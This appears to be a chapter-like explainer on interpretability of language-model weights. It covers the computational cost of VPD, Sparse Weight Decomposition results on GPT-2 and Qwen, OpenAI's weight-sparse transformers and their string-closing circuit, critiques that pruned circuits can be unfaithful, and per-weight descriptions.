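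The method also takes a lot of computation and tuning. The causal importance function is itself a transformer with eight layers and, going by its published dimensions, about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it examines. VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the original model. Estimated as parameters times tokens, training the importance function alone took roughly twice as much computation as training the original model, and the repeated adversarial passes add more. Applying the method to a new model usually means retuning at least three settings, often more. Decomposing only the part of a model that matters for a narrow set of texts might take less computation, but Bushnaq and colleagues haven't tried it.

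The method for grouping pieces into larger components is still rough. It groups them based only on which ones the model needs at the same position, so it could miss an induction head whose query and key pieces operate at different positions.

One criticism from outside the team is that the approach relies on each piece mattering at only a few tokens, while the circuits people most want to understand, such as one that pursues a hidden goal, might be active nearly all the time. The developers reply that VPD did find the pair of pieces for previous-token attention, which the model needs almost everywhere. They concede that several always-active circuits in the same layer would be hard to separate. Their importances would be 1 at every position, so the masks would never change them, and any way of dividing their sum into the same number of pieces would score equally well. Separating circuits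 that are very common but not always active should lower the loss in principle, but the developers don't know whether training would separate them in practice.

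## Sparse weights: factorised after training or trained from the start

A VPD piece of a 768 × 768 matrix reads from all 768 input dimensions and writes to all 768 output dimensions, so it would be a node with 1,536 arrows in a drawing of the circuit. This makes even a circuit with few pieces hard to follow. Tracing an output back three steps means checking 64 routes if each node has four incoming arrows, but about 450 million if each has 768.

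Researchers have tried two ways to get circuits with fewer connections. One is to factorise a trained model's matrices into sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros. The other is to keep most of the weights at zero during training. Both produce circuits rather than transition graphs, although the models trained with sparse weights also contain a transition table that can be read directly.

### An exact split with too many arrows

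Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix exactly into rank-one pieces. The read vectors of the pieces are all at right angles to one another, and so are the write vectors. Take a matrix with four inputs and three outputs:

```
            X     Y     Z
input 1     2     1     0
input 2     2     1     0
input 3     0     2     1
input 4     0     2     1
```

SVD splits it into two pieces:

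```
piece 1                    piece 2
1.0   1.5   0.5             1.0   −0.5   −0.5
1.0   1.5   0.5             1.0   −0.5   −0.5
1.0   1.5   0.5            −1.0    0.5    0.5
1.0   1.5   0.5            −1.0    0.5    0.5
```

The pieces add up to the original matrix, but each one connects to all four inputs and all three outputs, which makes 14 arrows. Input 1 has no effect on Z in the original matrix, but in the SVD, piece 1 adds 0.5 to Z and piece 2 subtracts it. Explaining what input 1 does therefore takes both pieces and all their arrows.

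In a simpler split, one unit reads inputs 1 and 2 and writes (2, 1, 0), and another reads inputs 3 and 4 and writes (0, 2, 1). This takes eight arrows, and input 1 involves only four of them. SVD cannot find this split because the two write vectors are not at right angles.

### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, search for splits of the simpler kind in trained language models. Their method, SWD, approximates a matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices:

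```
W ≈ A B

minimise     average over typical inputs h of  |hW − hAB|²
subject to   (nonzeros in A) + (nonzeros in B) ≤ K
```

Column i of A is the read vector of unit i, and row i of B is its write vector. Each nonzero entry of A is an arrow from an input to a unit, and each nonzero entry of B is an arrow from a unit to an output. For the small matrix above, K = 8 is enough for an exact answer:

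```
A =  1  0        B =  2  1  0
     1  0             0  2  1
     0  1
     0  1
```

Real matrices rarely have an exact sparse factorisation, so limiting K introduces errors. The location of these errors depends on the typical inputs h, which are collected by running ordinary text through the model. An error of 0.1 in a weight adds (0.1 × 10)² = 1 to the total squared error if the weight's input is usually about 10, but only 0.0001 if the input is usually about 0.1. The factors are therefore most accurate in the directions the model uses most.

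Finding the best sparse factors is NP-hard, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate solver from a compression method by Boza and Macko. The solver holds B fixed, fits A by least squares, and sets all but the largest entries of A to zero. It repeats these steps a few times, correcting for what the zeroing removed, then holds A fixed and fits B the same way. After 40 rounds of this for GPT-2, it freezes the pattern of zeros and refits the remaining values of one factor.

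SWD's units are sparse only relative to the pieces from SVD. The main test matrix, the output matrix of GPT-2's layer-8 MLP, has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, and SWD splits it into 768 units. If K is half the number of entries in the original matrix, a unit has 1,536 arrows on average, compared with 3,840 for a piece from SVD.

The arrows in this matrix also start and end at places without a clear meaning, running from MLP neurons to single dimensions of the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream need not affect the predictions, but it would change which sparse factors fit best.

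### Tests on GPT-2 and Qwen

Yan and colleagues tested SWD on four standard tasks, each a choice between right and wrong next tokens:

- greater-than: complete a range of years with a later year
- indirect objects: work out which of two people receives something
- docstrings: name the next argument in a function's documentation
- pronouns: choose "he" or "she" to match a name

They ranked the units by an estimate of how much each one helps the right answer, then selected the top ones. In the formulas below, "lead" is the average logit of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. Removing a unit means fixing it at its average value:

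```
sufficiency = lead with only the selected units / lead with all units
necessity   = lead with all units − lead without the selected units
```

They chose the units on one set of examples and measured both scores on another.

They compared SWD with transcoders and with VPD components on single matrices in GPT-2 small, three Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3.5-27B. (Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.) The Qwen tests omitted greater-than because the answers take more than one token. This table shows how much text each method used and how much the model's loss rose when the replacement took the matrix's place:

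| Replacement | GPT-2: tokens | GPT-2: rise in loss | Qwen3.5-27B: tokens | Qwen3.5-27B: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWD, half the entries | 16,384 | 0.0009 | 2,048 | −0.0004 |
| Narrower transcoder | 2.0 million | 0.0005 | 134 million | 0.0004 |
| Wider transcoder | 2.0 million | 0.0010 | 67 million | 0.0007 |
| Altered VPD | 4.2 million | 0.0009 | 200 million | 0.0018 |

SWD reached about the same loss with less than 1% of the text, though Yan and colleagues don't claim an equal saving in computation. The negative figure for Qwen suggests that the loss of a 27-billion-parameter model is not very sensitive to errors in one matrix.

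At a similar loss, SWD reached the same sufficiency and necessity with far fewer arrows than the other methods. On greater-than, when Yan and colleagues set the removed units to zero instead of their averages, a sparser version of SWD kept the full lead with 12,303 arrows, while the narrower transcoder needed 184,320. Based on the average number of arrows per unit, these counts correspond to about 16 SWD units and 48 transcoder features. Of the roughly 15-fold difference, a factor of three comes from using fewer units and a factor of five from the limit on arrows per unit, which Yan and colleagues set in advance. The sparser SWD also raised the model's loss by 0.008, much more than the others did, and its 12,303 arrows are still far too many to read.

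SWD's advantage was less clear for replacing a whole MLP, which is what transcoders normally do. SWD often still needed fewer arrows for the same necessity, but the transcoder did about as well in several comparisons of sufficiency and number of units.

The comparison with VPD needs more caution because the results concern a different method that uses the same kind of pieces. VPD is usually trained to preserve the model's final predictions, but on the single GPT-2 matrix this never brought it close enough to the original loss for a fair comparison, even after 1.6 billion tokens. Yan and colleagues therefore used a local objective, minimising the squared difference between the original matrix's output and that of the pieces multiplied by their importances. The only other term in the altered loss is a penalty on the importances. They also removed the random and adversarial masks, and used a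 small MLP to predict importances instead of the eight-layer transformer in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

The test is also fairly weak because it removes everything outside the selected set in one fixed way. The six-piece graph for "her" passed a similar test but then failed under adversarial masks.

### Is it the sparsity that helps?

Any factorisation creates units that one can rank and remove, so the results might not depend on sparsity. Yan and colleagues tested this by applying the same procedure to two exact but dense factorisations of the GPT-2 matrix, the SVD and one that used random orthogonal directions. Both needed more arrows than SWD, partly because each dense unit has 3,840 by construction. When they counted units instead, the dense versions did about as well as SWD on indirect objects and at low levels of necessity on docstrings, but SWD needed fewer units in most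 other cases.

SWD can also run without any text. It then minimises the squared difference between W and AB, so errors in all directions count equally. With a quarter of the original number of entries, this version approximated the weights more closely than the usual version (a relative error of 0.366 compared with 0.415), but the usual version preserved the model's predictions better. Because the version without text needs only the weights, researchers could apply it to every checkpoint of a training run, though Yan and colleagues haven't tried this.

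One of its circuits kept 96% of the lead on docstrings with just 3 of the 768 units. The rest of GPT-2 stayed intact, so either those three units account for most of what the matrix contributes to this task, or the task hardly depends on the matrix. Yan and colleagues don't report the sufficiency with no units selected, which would help decide between these explanations.

There is little evidence that people can interpret the units. Yan and colleagues asked a language model to describe the passages that most activated six highly ranked units for the greater-than task. Four of the descriptions involved numbers, quantities or measurements, but the passages came from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, much of it apparently about lobsters. The units may also change with the text, the starting values or the chosen sparsity. They recommend treating the circuits as explanations specific to a task and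 a procedure.

### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI imposed sparsity during training instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero.

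This makes individual dimensions of the residual stream more meaningful than in GPT-2. A neuron that can read from only a few dimensions can't make much use of a concept spread over hundreds, so training tends to put each concept in one or a few dimensions.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two tokens, such as the right closing quote for a string. For each task, they trained a mask over the model's nodes, such as its neurons and attention channels, and fixed the removed nodes at their average activations. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the right token. The sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits from dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary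 as well as sufficient.

Making a model sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Making it wider without adding nonzero weights improved both.

The models also contain a separate bigram table, a dense matrix with a row and a column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary. The model adds the current token's row to its logits. Gao and colleagues included the table so that the sparse weights would not have to store bigram frequencies, and it lowered the loss. Unlike the product W_E W_U, the table has no limit on its rank, and each cell is a parameter one can look up.

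Even so, the cells may not match the frequencies in the training text, because training adjusts the table together with every other path to the logits. Other paths could compensate for a misleading cell, as they did for the weight from "IN" to "utions" in the tiny language model. The approach also works best with a small vocabulary, since the number of cells grows with the square of its size.

### A circuit with nine edges

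The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its input contains an opening bracket followed by a double or single quote, and the model must later close the string with the same kind of quote. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening token:

```
opening quote → neuron 985, positive for both kinds       → key
opening quote → neuron 460, positive for double quotes,
                            negative for single quotes    → value
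```

A later attention head uses neuron 985 to find the opening quote and neuron 460 to determine what to copy. Its query is nearly constant. As an invented example, suppose the opening quote has an attention score of 6 and each of 20 other tokens has a score of 0. The quote then gets 95% of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head outputs +0.95 or −0.95, and the sign determines the type of closing quote.

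This circuit resembles the skip-trigrams of a one-layer model, but it also passes through an MLP, and the whole circuit fits in a small diagram. The two neurons and the key and value channels have 41 edges in total, 9 of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by following edges, without knowing the task in advance.

They are less optimistic about a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the result over the whole context, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Their simplified diagram of it has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network.

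That account implies that the model should mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 20 tokens they give 0.1, the same as one bracket among 10. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list also led the model to predict two closing brackets. These are good tests of the explanation because they check its predictions on the complete model, with nothing removed.

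Training a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training a dense model of comparable ability, and running it is similarly inefficient. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists both problems.

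One way around this inefficiency is to use a sparse model to help interpret a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model along with maps, called bridges, between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They then changed the sparse model's "double or single quote" channel and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar attempt with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect.

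Yan and colleagues compared the two approaches on a whole model. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse factors, which gave a loss of 3.90, then reduced it to 3.44 by adjusting only the nonzero values. The factorisation and adjustment used 21 million tokens, not counting the text OpenAI had already used to train GPT-2. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. Yan and colleagues evaluated this model little more than halfway through its planned training, and 32% of its weights were nonzero, a much higher share than in the models of Gao and colleagues.

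The sparsely trained model's circuits did about as well as SWD's on the greater-than and pronoun tasks. On the docstring and indirect-object tasks, removing them had almost no effect or even improved performance. But Yan and colleagues looked for this model's circuits only among its MLP neurons. Finding an indirect object requires moving names between positions, which only attention can do, so the poor result may be weak evidence against sparse training.

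### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments of Gao and colleagues on simple English stories. Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that these look interpretable, though the advantage was weaker on a task about question marks. But the circuits often didn't describe what the model was doing.

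Choosing what to remove from a model can create a behaviour the model didn't have, as with the masks that found bigrams in random networks. The simplest demonstration uses a nonsense task in which, after a phrase such as "when Leo went home,", the circuit should predict "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. No model would learn this from stories, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of predicting "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

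Circuits for real tasks had related faults. In the original model, one attention head attended from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys for this head, so the head attended equally to every token. It still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost exclusively on names. Other nodes changed function, including one that responded to male names in the original model but to female names in the circuit.

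Drori also tested circuits on prompts unlike those used for pruning. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The pruning prompts all had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 found a circuit that was accurate enough on the original prompts, but many of those circuits were almost always wrong on the new ones.

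Part of the problem may be how Drori removed nodes. In most experiments, Drori set them to zero because that gave smaller circuits than the averages Gao and colleagues used. Drori suspects in hindsight that averages would have been more faithful, though the pronoun task would have taken about 100 nodes. Normalisation also contributes, because the residual stream is smaller with most nodes gone and the final normalisation scales up whatever is left. Keeping the original scale made the circuits much larger, and it improved the results on new prompts in one model but worsened them in another.

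Drori blames the faults on the pruning, not the sparse training, and the evidence supports that. Much of the criticism doesn't apply to the bracket circuit, because it correctly predicted new errors in the unpruned model. The criticism applies more to the claim that circuits are 16 times smaller, since that claim rests on a search for the smallest set of nodes that gives the right answers. It may apply somewhat less to SWD's circuits because Yan and colleagues ranked the units once, without searching for combinations that work together, but they did not check for the faults Drori found.

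### One description for each weight

Pruning is unnecessary if each weight can be explained on its own. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, using MLP weights from Gao and colleagues' models and from Drori's. They set a single weight to zero, ran the model on ordinary text, and recorded where the predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify the positions where the weight matters.

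To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function was true, and then everywhere except where it was false:

```
recovery = share of the lost performance that returns
           when the weight stays only where the function is true
inverse  = the same share when the weight stays only where it is false
score    = the smaller of  recovery  and  1 − inverse
```

A description passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the function is true at no more than half of all positions. A function that was true at a random half of the positions would score about 0.5. For one weight in the OpenAI model, a function that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from" passed with an almost perfect score. Keeping the weight only at those tokens restored all the lost performance, and keeping it only at the other tokens restored none.

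Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then scored the chosen descriptions on text that had played no part in writing them. They also applied a stricter test, which requires the average score over ten further samples to be reliably high:

| Model | Passes on new text | Passes the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
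| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages count only nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches neither column. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35%, in line with the column for new text. The exact share is uncertain because it varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions. The order of the four models stayed the same, so the advantage of sparse training is more certain than its size.

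The descriptions can reveal more than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in the OpenAI model seems to detect numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the descriptions link different weights to one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that responds to verbs such as "whispered" and "said" has negative weights for "thought" and "believed", which keep it from responding to verbs of thinking.

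Most of the functions only look up the current token, and a few also check its neighbours. They identify when a weight matters but not what it does. One weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the probability of a closing quote where the string should continue. Functions limited to the current token scored at most −0.98 for this weight, because the same token can occur inside or outside a string. The best score rose to 0.83 when functions could also use the previous eight tokens.
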